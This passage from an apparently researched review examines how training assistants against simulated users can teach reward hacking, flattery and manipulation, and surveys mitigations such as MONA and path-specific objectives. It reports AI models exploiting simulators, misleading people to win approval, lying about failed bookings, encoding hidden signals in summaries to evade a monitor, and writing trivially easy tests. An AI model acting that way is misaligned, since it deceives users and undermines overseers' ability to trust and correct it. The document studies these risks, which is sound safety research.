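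This kind of test ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, which makes it a useful early warning. It was much worse at measuring the size of the improvement. The assistant trained on simple role-playing scored about 12 points above the untrained one with both fine-tuned simulators, but people could not tell the two apart.

One possible reason is that the judges in these tests were the same two models that supplied the reward in training. An assistant can learn a judge's quirks just as it can learn a simulator's, and these judges may give high scores to polished replies full of bullet points. Changing only the simulator doesn't rule this out. The tasks also differed between the two tests, so the judges may not explain the whole discrepancy.

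Using a more capable language model to play the user did not clearly help. When the newer Qwen3 models played the user with personas, the trained assistants met 57.5% of the WildBench requirements with the 14-billion-parameter user model and 59.2% with the 32-billion one, compared with 57.7% for the original model. The larger model probably writes more fluently without behaving more like a typical user. Larger fine-tuned simulators did help. Assistants trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, respectively. The larger simulators were also better at predicting what real users would write next.

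### Learned simulators as training environments

Fine-tuning a simulator on real conversations doesn't stop an assistant from exploiting it. Suh and colleagues point out that their simulator learned how people respond to the assistants in WildChat. As the new assistant changes, it can steer conversations into situations the simulator has never seen. The simulator's messages then become unrealistic, and the assistant may be rewarded for exploiting the errors. Starting from real conversations and simulating only a turn or two would limit this, but would also remove the reward for a clarifying question that only helps later in the conversation.

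The fine-tuned simulator from Suh and colleagues was flawed to begin with. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators on 2,000 tasks, many with several requirements. It counted a conversation as valid if the simulated user conveyed at least 80% of the requirements, ended the conversation, avoided basic errors such as repeating itself, and got past at least one of three detectors of artificial text. Suh and colleagues' simulator produced a valid conversation only 14.1% of the time, though this was the best result among earlier simulators. A simulator can evidently fail a strict test of realism and still train a better assistant than role-playing does.

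Gul and colleagues reached 46.2% by using reinforcement learning on the simulator itself, with a reward for seeming human to a detector. When they kept the detector fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to maximise this reward by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, so they had to retrain the detector every 25 steps. A developer who builds a better simulator this way can therefore run into the same problem when training the simulator, which can exploit whatever scores its realism.

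Phan and colleagues also trained their simulator with reinforcement learning, on tasks that included 13 difficult habits of real users, such as judging an answer by a standard they never mentioned or adding requirements halfway through. They then froze the simulator and used it to train an assistant, Qwen3-8B, in five of the environments built by Qian and colleagues. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.5 playing the user. They tested both assistants in eight environments, three of them new, with nine simulators that neither assistant had trained with.

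The assistant trained with the learned simulator scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with all nine, averaging 29.54 compared with 26.10 for the assistant trained with GPT-5.5. The untrained model averaged about 18.5, so training with GPT-5.5 also taught the assistant a good deal that carried over. Adding coaching notes based on the simulated user's private thoughts raised the average to 31.09. No people talked to these assistants, and the results of Suh and colleagues show that people may not notice a gain measured with unfamiliar simulators.

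The learned simulator can also be too difficult. In one shopping task, the customer doesn't like to share information. The real participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5 gave identifying details straight away, while the learned simulator refused throughout and asked for a transfer. If the simulated customer always refuses, GRPO has no successful conversation to reinforce.

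The results in the persuasion environment bear most directly on influence, because the reward there is a change in the simulated user's attitude. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user, which leaves eight simulators:

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto-8B | 50.4 | 42.5 | 63.5 |
| Osim-8B | 49.6 | 34.9 | 36.1 |
| HumanLM-8B | 46.0 | 38.5 | 46.0 |
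| Sotopia-7B | 48.8 | 46.4 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 57.5 | 45.2 | 61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.8 | 38.5 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.9 | 22.2 | 26.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.3 | 8.7 | 13.1 |

Training with GPT-5.5 as the simulator made the assistant less persuasive with all eight simulators, although persuasion was one of the training tasks. Training with the learned simulator made it more persuasive with four of them and less persuasive with three. Even before training, the assistant's score depended heavily on the simulator and was almost five times as high with GPT-5.6 as with Kimi K3.

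Simulator hacking would explain the GPT-5.5 column, since the assistant may have learned what persuades GPT-5.5 and become worse at persuading others. But the assistant was learning five tasks at once and may have improved at the other tasks at the expense of persuasion. Phan and colleagues did not include GPT-5.5 among the test simulators, though the assistant's persuasion score with it would help to decide between these explanations. Persuasion learned on one simulator can also work on others, as Liu and colleagues showed with persuaders trained on that task alone.

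The problem may not appear in short training runs. In the experiment with the predictable customer, the decline began after 600 to 700 steps, which is more than 300,000 conversations if each step used as many as in the main runs of Zeng and colleagues. Suh and colleagues used about 100,000 conversations per assistant, and Phan and colleagues used about 51,000. The tasks and models are too different for an exact comparison, but an assistant that shows no sign of exploiting its simulator after 50,000 conversations might still start to later.

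## Whether learned influence works on real people

Tests with unfamiliar simulators can't show whether people would respond to what an assistant has learned, because those simulators are language models too. Learned influence matters outside the simulation only if a model's writing can change people's beliefs, moods or ratings, training can strengthen that effect, and tactics learned on simulated users still work on people. There is strong evidence that models can influence people, fairly good evidence that training can help them do it, and very little evidence on whether tactics carry over from simulation.

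### The missing experiment

A direct test would take four steps:

1. Train one copy of an assistant on whole conversations, with the simulated user's ratings, mood or beliefs as the reward.
2. Train another copy in the same way, but give each reply credit only for the reward in its own turn.
3. Stop training, and randomly assign people to talk to one of the two copies or to the untrained model.
4. Measure people's beliefs and moods before and after, collect their ratings, and have someone outside the conversation score the help they received.

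If the trained copies influenced people more than the untrained model did, without helping them more, the learned influence would have carried over to real people. If the copy with the long horizon also influenced them more than the other copy did, the difference would come from counting later turns. No published study appears to have done all of this. Liu and colleagues' persuader did well against several simulated listeners, but they list whether this transfers to people as an open question.

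The test would need a large but feasible number of people. Suppose training moves people an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and their final answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for their starting answers. Researchers would need about 1,200 people per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

Ethics is probably a larger obstacle than cost. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they look for small changes in belief and behaviour. A trained assistant adds a further problem because training can produce tactics that nobody expected, whereas researchers who prompt a model at least know which tactics they asked for. One model that Williams and colleagues trained told a man three days off methamphetamine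 to take a small dose.

*Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) tests persuasion and bargaining only with public datasets and simulated users, because of concerns about undue influence on real ones. Informed consent affects what an experiment measures. Participants in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* knew beforehand that they would have a persuasive conversation with an AI, and people who expect persuasion may resist it more than ordinary users do.

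A milder version of the experiment seems feasible. Researchers could train the assistants on low-stakes subjects, read samples of their replies before anyone talks to them, and explain everything to participants afterwards, as Akbulut and colleagues did with a video and a compulsory quiz. The experiment would be less informative about dangerous advice, but it would show whether influence learned on simulated users works on real people at all.

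### From simulated conversations to real donations

*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest existing experiment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to ask for donations to the charity Save the Children, starting from 1,017 recorded conversations between people. They used a language model to review each finished conversation and suggest what the fundraiser should have written instead at various points. Another model, fine-tuned on the recordings, generated how the conversation might have continued from there, and a language model estimated the resulting donation. They then trained the fundraising model on the recorded and generated conversations with offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of conversations. The reward was the donation at the end, so early messages were credited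 for later success.

Hong and colleagues then had 15 people talk to the agents, in nine conversations each. The participants could donate up to $2 and keep whatever they didn't give away. GPT-3.5 also played simulated donors, in 400 conversations per agent. The average donations included these:

| Agent | From people | From simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted to plan its strategy | $0.51 | $0.40 |
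| Small model imitating the best recorded conversations | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Small model, reinforcement learning on conversations GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| Small model, reinforcement learning on recorded and rewritten conversations | $0.57 | $0.85 |

Reinforcement learning raised donations considerably more than imitation with the same small model, both with simulated users and with people, as one would expect if the learned tactics carried over. But the best agent's advantage over prompted GPT-3.5 shrank from 45 cents with simulated users to 6 cents with people. The agent that had learned from GPT-3.5's invented conversations led prompted GPT-3.5 by 24 cents in simulation and by 1 cent with people. That agent may have had an unfair advantage in simulation, because GPT-3.5 also played the donors there.

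Hong and colleagues offer another explanation for the larger gains in simulation: half of the simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical, and their best agent was especially good with such people. The human results are too noisy to show which explanation is right. Donations to the best agent had a standard deviation of 75 cents, so a lead of a few cents could easily be chance.

Other experiments have also moved from simulation to people, but none fully answers the question. El and Zou found that people preferred one model's product descriptions after it had trained on a simulated audience's choices, but each description was a single message rather than a conversation. When people rated Feng and colleagues' travel assistant, the benefit of its emotion features could have been due to chance. Suh and colleagues showed that people can notice the benefit of training with a realistic simulator,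 but their training rewarded helpfulness rather than influence.

### Training on people's changes of mind

There is better evidence on whether training can make a model more persuasive, because several groups have trained models on real people's reactions. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked about politics with language models that were trying to persuade them.

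To make the models more persuasive, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would shift, given the conversation so far. The persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies in each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The objective is similar to that of reinforcement learning that rewards influence on the user, but this method isn't reinforcement learning because the persuading model doesn't change.

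This method moved people an extra 2.32 points on a 100-point scale when used with two Llama models. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, the same as that of a version of GPT-4o without the method. The average gain was only 0.63 points for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively, perhaps because the models' candidate replies were too similar.

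Reinforcement learning could plausibly achieve more than choosing among 12 candidate replies. If a model uses a tactic in one reply in a thousand, the tactic will appear among the 12 only about 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning would make the tactic more common in the next conversation, which choosing among candidates doesn't do.

The method also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. This seems to be a side effect of making more claims, which was strongly associated with persuasion. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. With the simulated jurors, by contrast, false information was strongly associated with a rise in belief.

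In contrast, fine-tuning the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations didn't make them significantly more persuasive, but their claims became more accurate. Imitation did increase persuasion in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, by Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026). The 835 participants read texts on ten political issues, and fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised the average change in attitude from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale. Further training on which arguments had persuaded people most raised it only to 0.185, a difference that could be due to chance. The two stages used the same data, so there may have been little left to learn. Training can evidently make a model more persuasive, but it's hard to predict which kind will.

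Training can also make a model more persuasive when nobody intends it to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary judgements of whether an answer was right. After training, the answers were no more accurate, but people who had a few minutes to check them accepted wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points in a reading task and 18 in a programming task. The study is the clearest evidence that training for approval can teach models to influence people as a side effect, although it tested single answers and had no simulated user.

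### Flattery and the ratings people give

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied flattery directly in *PRISM-X*. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 68,000 ratings that 1,500 people gave to various models' replies in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The participants rated the fine-tuned model 4.3 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale. A version that also adapted to each person's past ratings scored 5.8 points higher than the original.

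A language model judge scored the fine-tuned models 0.50 points higher for flattery on a scale from 1 to 10. They also scored 0.63 higher for behaving like a friend and 0.46 higher for giving specific answers. To see what people were rewarding, Kirk and colleagues estimated how each trait related to the ratings while allowing for the length of the replies:

| Trait | Increase after fine-tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
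|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Behaving like a friend | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Specific answers | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |

If these relationships are causal, flattery added about one point to the fine-tuned models' ratings and more specific answers added about two, so people reward flattery, but less than they reward a useful answer. The ratings are short-term and don't measure how people feel about a flattering assistant after several months.

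Something similar happened in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model flattered them. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. A short test can therefore favour a model that many people come to dislike.

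### Commercial tests

Companies can test on far more people than academics can, but their tests rarely separate influence from better service. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up, or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used the predictions to choose training examples. Paid annotators' preferences remained the main reward. In week-long randomised tests, seven of eight new models increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. People evidently respond to this kind of training, but they may keep chatting because the characters have become more enjoyable to talk to.

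Sales provide a more direct measure of influence. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that negotiates prices with hotel managers for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel agency. In 9,653 real conversations, it reached agreement on 25.3% of requests, compared with 19.3% for the existing system. But the existing system was an older kind of dialogue program, so much of the gain may have come from using a large language model rather than from reinforcement learning.

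In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) made a fairer comparison by testing a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations against GPT-5.2. Both agents had the same chat window, instructions and product information on 100 websites. The training favoured messages that came before a booking or a stated intention to buy over messages that came before the customer left. Among visitors who used the chat, purchases and other conversions were 21.6% higher with the trained agent. Tannenbaum's company sells that agent. The two agents also started from different underlying models, so the training may not explain the whole difference. As with the hotel negotiations, the training used no simulated users.

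### How far prompted models can move people

Models can change people's minds even without special training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted models with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The models moved people's views on British policy about 13 points further than a neutral chat did, compared with 8.3 points for the debaters. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to the debaters' message length and writing speed.

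In another test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fading matters a great deal for society but hardly at all for the training incentive, because a reward given at the end of the conversation doesn't depend on how long the new belief lasts.

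Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation more specifically, with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Gemini 3 Pro discussed public policy, finance or health with them while pursuing a hidden goal. In one condition, the researchers instructed the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read information cards that favoured one side.

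The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, including their decisions about money, though the results varied by subject and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed. Researchers therefore can't conclude from an increase in manipulative tactics after training in simulation that people would be influenced more, or from a low count that people would be safe.

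### Which tactics would carry over

Some of what models learn in simulation would probably work on people. Invented evidence is a likely example, because people seem to be bad at noticing it. In the debating experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A model that learned to invent a witness for a simulated juror might persuade people no better than one that used real evidence well, but few people would notice the invention.

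Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant in a simulated copy of their experiment. The simulated users favoured flattering models about as strongly as the real participants did. In both groups, a more flattering reply was followed by a slightly more flattering message from the user, and the effect was the same size. These are statistical associations, but they suggest that a simulated user can be quite a good guide to how much people reward flattery.

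The same comparison gave a different result for friendliness. When a model behaved more like a friend, people were friendlier in their next message. Simulated users were very friendly from the start, whatever the model did. Training on them could therefore teach an assistant that building a relationship has no effect, although it does affect real people. This error would make the assistant look safer in simulation than it would be after training on real users.

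The assistant may also behave differently with people. The same models were more flattering with simulated users than with people, by 0.41 points on the ten-point scale, partly because simulated users write differently. A learned tactic might not carry over because nothing in a real person's messages prompts the assistant to use it.

Pressure is the learned tactic least likely to work on real people. Simulated jurors and debaters have changed their stated beliefs because a persuader told them to, and simulated customers show too much interest after a sales pitch. Chen warns that training with simulated customers who rarely resist will reward pressure that real customers ignore or punish. An assistant that learned to pressure people this way would annoy them more than it influenced them.

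It's harder to say how well subtler strategies would work on real people. Liu and colleagues' persuader, for example, learned to ask about the listener's concerns, then offer a detailed plan and request a commitment. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, models told to use deep canvassing, a technique based on listening and sharing experiences, were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Facts and evidence worked best. But people who talked to the AI fundraiser rated it well above the professionals for helping them plan how to act and for leading them towards a commitment. Changing someone's opinion on taxes may call for different strategies from getting them to act, which is what Liu and colleagues trained their persuader to do.

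Even poor transfer could matter if the developer later trains the assistant on real users' ratings. Training rarely reinforces flattery if the starting model hardly ever flatters. But if training in simulation raises the rate to one conversation in twenty, more than a fifth of GRPO's five-conversation groups will include a flattering one. Training on real users' ratings would then discourage tactics that only worked on the simulator but reinforce flattery wherever people rate it highly.

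## Ways to reduce the incentive

A developer who doesn't want an assistant to learn to influence its users can change the objective, the source of the reward, the training data or the simulated user. The incentive exists because the assistant gets credit for later ratings it can affect, and only a change to the objective addresses that cause. The other changes reduce the reward for particular kinds of influence or make them harder to learn.

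### Choosing whose ratings count

Under real-time and final reward, the assistant can change the person who gives the scores. Carroll and colleagues compare these two objectives with six others. In the notation used earlier, where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, the six are:

- **Initial reward** scores every turn as the user would have scored it at the start: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₁).
- **Natural-shift reward** scores each turn from the states the user might have been in by then without the assistant, weighted by their probability: Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ).
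- **Constrained real-time reward** keeps the sum Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), but allows only policies with P(θ₁, …, θ_H | π) = P(θ₁, …, θ_H | π₀), which leave the user's development unchanged.
- **Myopic reward** counts only the current turn: R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ).
- **Privileged reward** scores every turn from one state θ* that the developer considers the right one: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ*).
- **ParetoUD** allows only policies that every possible state of the user rates at least as highly as doing nothing: EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for all θ, where EU_θ is the expected total if state θ scored every turn. Among these, it picks a policy that no other allowed policy can beat in one state without doing worse in another.

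In the flattery example, the user starts sober and would have stayed sober with a plain, candid assistant. The original example had the user rate the flattering reply 0.5. The last column shows what happens if the user likes flattery straight away and rates it 0.7:

| Objective | Candid opening | Flattery rated 0.5 | Flattery rated 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward, three turns | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
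| Initial or natural-shift reward, three turns | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Myopic reward, first turn | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Initial and natural-shift reward both score the later turns as the sober user would, at 0.6 each, so candour totals 1.8 and flattery 1.7. Candour also scores higher under myopic reward. But if flattery's immediate reward is 0.7, flattery scores higher under all three objectives. It then also wins under ParetoUD if elation adds 0.3 to every rating, because both the sober and the elated user would prefer the flattering conversation. Only the constrained objective rules out flattery, because flattery elates a user who would otherwise stay sober. For the same reason, the constrained objective would rule out cheering up someone who is sad.

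These objectives therefore stop rewarding the assistant for making a user easier to please later, but most of them still reward it for giving users something bad that they already like. In most of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the harmful reply earned a good rating immediately, so changing the scoring of later turns would have had little effect.

Each objective also has its own problems. Initial reward can lock in a user's starting preferences. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot's user initially endorses unhealthy thought patterns, so the chatbot learns to encourage them, even if the user was about to start questioning them. Initial reward can also push people away from their original state. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system optimizing initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he would then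 score every step −10.

Natural-shift reward avoids lock-in, but it also means not helping people change for the better in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. Privileged reward works only if the developer chooses the right state, and it can still favour moving the user out of that state, as Derek's case shows.

The constrained objective and ParetoUD tend to be too restrictive. In his natural state, Bob rates any conspiracy theory below being left alone, so the only policy that passes ParetoUD is to do nothing. Diana's case has the same numbers, so her AI trainer could never nudge her off the couch. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no other policy passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

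### Scoring as if the user had not changed

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes a more thorough change. It calls part of a situation delicate if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Let U be the total reward, let Z(a) be how the delicate part develops after action a, and let ā be a default action. Ordinary training maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(a)). A path-specific objective maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(ā)), which is the total reward action a would get if the delicate part developed as it does under the default.

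The paper illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific calculation assumes that the person is still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to changes that it had no incentive to cause.

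Natural-shift reward would have a sober user score a conversation in which an elated user wrote half the messages. A path-specific objective would have the sober user write those messages too, so it also covers a case that an external judge misses, where a flattered user stops objecting and this makes the assistant look better.

The developer has to estimate how the user would have changed under the default. The paper suggests simulating a trusted policy, writing a rule for how the state normally changes, or freezing the state at its starting value. Experiments with real people can't generally identify these effects beyond a single step, but a simulation can, with some extra assumptions. If a simulated user has a mood score, for example, the developer could reset it before each new message.

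The published test is simpler, using the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues and treating users' preferences as delicate. Path-specific training slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But preferences drifted even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing an incentive protects people only if the system's ordinary behaviour is harmless. An assistant that already flatters everyone may well continue even if flattery no longer brings extra reward.

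### Crediting each reply with its own turn

A developer can also shorten the horizon to one turn and ask an overseer to judge how useful a reply will be later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The assistant maximises

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the reply improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must predict this without seeing what actually happened next.

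Suppose a clarifying question is rated only 0.4 but raises the rating of each of the next two replies from 0.6 to 0.8. Over three turns, asking the question scores 2.0 in total, while answering straight away scores 1.8. Purely myopic training would still favour answering straight away, because that reply is rated 0.6 on the first turn and the question only 0.4. An overseer who expects the question to improve the next two replies can add 0.4 to its rating, which raises it to 0.8, above the 0.6 for the immediate answer. The same overseer would see no later benefit in flattery and add nothing, so flattery would stay at 0.5, below the 0.6 for candour.

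Farquhar and colleagues prove that this assistant has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses a reply. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current reply. The method also doesn't help if flattery earns 0.7 immediately, and Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy within a single reply.

In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivially easy tests, and its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote better code.

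In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications, then decide on each loan from its own summary. Nationality predicted the right answer, but a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for one nationality than for another.

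The approval has to be a real prediction. When the researchers replaced it with the result of letting a frozen model finish the loan task, the hidden signals came back, because the model being trained could learn to steer the frozen one. Methods such as that of Wu and colleagues, which score a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue, may have the same problem.

*RLHS* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It shows the evaluator simulated consequences of the assistant's advice before asking for a rating. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this made the advice more useful than training on immediate feedback did, and satisfaction stayed high. People otherwise rate advice before they find out whether it was good, a problem MONA doesn't address. Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes once again rewards multi-step manipulation.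 Which risk is greater probably depends on the outcome used. An assistant can easily use conversation to influence whether a simulated user is still pleased three turns later, but not whether a hotel has a record of the booking.

Document-editing experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that shorter horizons can also make an assistant less helpful. MONA is meant to recover the lost foresight through an overseer's approval, but a good approval signal is hard to build.

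*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests this in a small grid game where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with exact approval eliminated cheating and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the exact approval with a learned model of it. The best version never cheated either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Too little training may explain much of this failure, since Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

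Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still detect most reward hacking and the method may reduce performance. They also describe a compromise that counts rewards from the next few turns and relies on approval for anything later. In the flattery example, however, counting just one later turn is enough to make flattery the higher-reward choice.

### Taking the reward from someone else

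When an external judge provides the reward, the assistant learns to get high scores from the judge instead of pleasing the user. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found this at the healthcare company Sword Health, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, when they trained a model to act as a counsellor using a reward model that predicts which replies clinical psychologists would prefer. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of the replies began with "Okay".

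Training on longer conversations didn't prevent this. When the counsellor model exchanged messages with a simulated patient for up to four replies, the benchmark score again rose and then fell as the reward increased. Retraining the reward model on the bad habits already found didn't help either, because the counsellor model picked up mostly different ones.

Adding penalties during training did help. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 sampled replies, looks for habits that the reward model seems to overrate, and writes a description of at most one new habit. A judge then subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each listed habit that a reply shows. With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80.

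This method works for habits that appear everywhere, but would work less well for harm aimed at a few users. Each sample of replies comes from 16 conversations, and a new penalty needs evidence from at least two of them. If 2% of users are gameable, only about 4% of samples would include two or more gameable users. The method also drops a penalty when no sampled reply triggers it, so a useful penalty might not last.

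### Penalising false beliefs

A developer can also keep the reward for the task and subtract a penalty for misleading the user. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure this with belief misalignment:

M = (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁) / n.

Here φ is a list of facts, each marked 1 if true and 0 if false. The listener's probabilities for those facts are b₀ before the conversation and bₙ after the speaker's n messages. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose a house has no garage, and two messages from the seller raise the buyer's probability that it has one from 0.5 to 0.9. The error has grown from 0.5 to 0.9, so M = 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. If the messages had instead lowered the buyer's probability to 0.1, M would have been −0.2.

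Abdulhai and colleagues tested the belief misalignment measure in four simulated settings: a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two agents dividing up a set of items. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.74 for a measure of how far beliefs had moved in either direction and 0.61 for a count of false statements.

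They then trained a model on the house-viewing task alone. The results, on a scale where lower misalignment is better, include these:

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before any fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

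The paper's main result is a 77.6% reduction in deception, from 0.49 for the instruction-tuned version to 0.11, but the task reward also fell by about a quarter. Some of that loss may be desirable, because an honest seller shouldn't persuade buyers to view houses that don't suit them. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations halved misalignment with almost no loss of task reward, so it may be the better choice if sales also matter.

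The penalty requires a list of facts that the developer already knows, which is available for a house but mostly not for a conversation about someone's marriage. The listener's beliefs also come from a language model, and they may change differently from a person's. The formula does not penalize flattery that creates no false belief about the listed facts, or leaving out a drawback if the user's belief about it stays the same. Because the formula divides by the number of messages, the same false belief counts half as much in a conversation twice as long.

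### Filtering the training data

Williams and colleagues kept their reward unchanged and instead mixed two public collections of safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. The models did score better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

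Before training, they also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it considered harmful. One version of this filter used a general instruction, and another used a written set of principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2, and a fourth used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every case, and combining their advantages didn't always work.

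In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. The model instead learned to steer the user away from booking, which is harder to notice.

A filter changes which conversations the algorithm learns from, but not how highly users rate them. Suppose users give a false confirmation 9 out of 10, a tactful attempt to change their mind 7, and an honest error message 4. If the filter catches only the false confirmation, the attempt to change their mind becomes the highest-rated option left. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Their loan experiment found the same problem with a penalty instead of a filter.

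The harmful conversations that the filter missed only partly explain why the models learned to behave harmfully. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations. The models trained only on borderline conversations that passed the filter, and evidently generalised from those to harmful behaviour.

### Building a better simulated user

Changing the simulated user can at least stop training from rewarding tactics that work only on language models. Varying the simulated users makes it harder for the model to rely on one simulator's quirks, but it usually also makes the persuasion the model learns more robust, as the courtroom experiments showed.

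Adding a type of simulated user to training doesn't guarantee that the assistant will serve that type better. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with simulated users whose replies only partly reached the agent. These agents served such users no better than agents trained with users whose full replies arrived, whether the partial-reply users were used throughout training, mixed with ordinary ones, or introduced gradually. The missing information was unavailable to the agent, and asking again recovered little of it. Gullible users are a different case, but a developer would still need to test whether including them teaches the assistant to treat them well.

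A simulated user should also resist bare assertions and repeated pressure while still responding to good arguments. Making the user more sceptical overall isn't enough, since a sceptical juror in Wei and colleagues' work led the smaller prosecutor model to use false information more often. Developers can test for this directly by giving the same simulated user an argument, an unsupported claim and a repetition of that claim, and comparing how much each changes its view. The Bayesian-network simulator described earlier did better than ordinary role-playing on a similar test.

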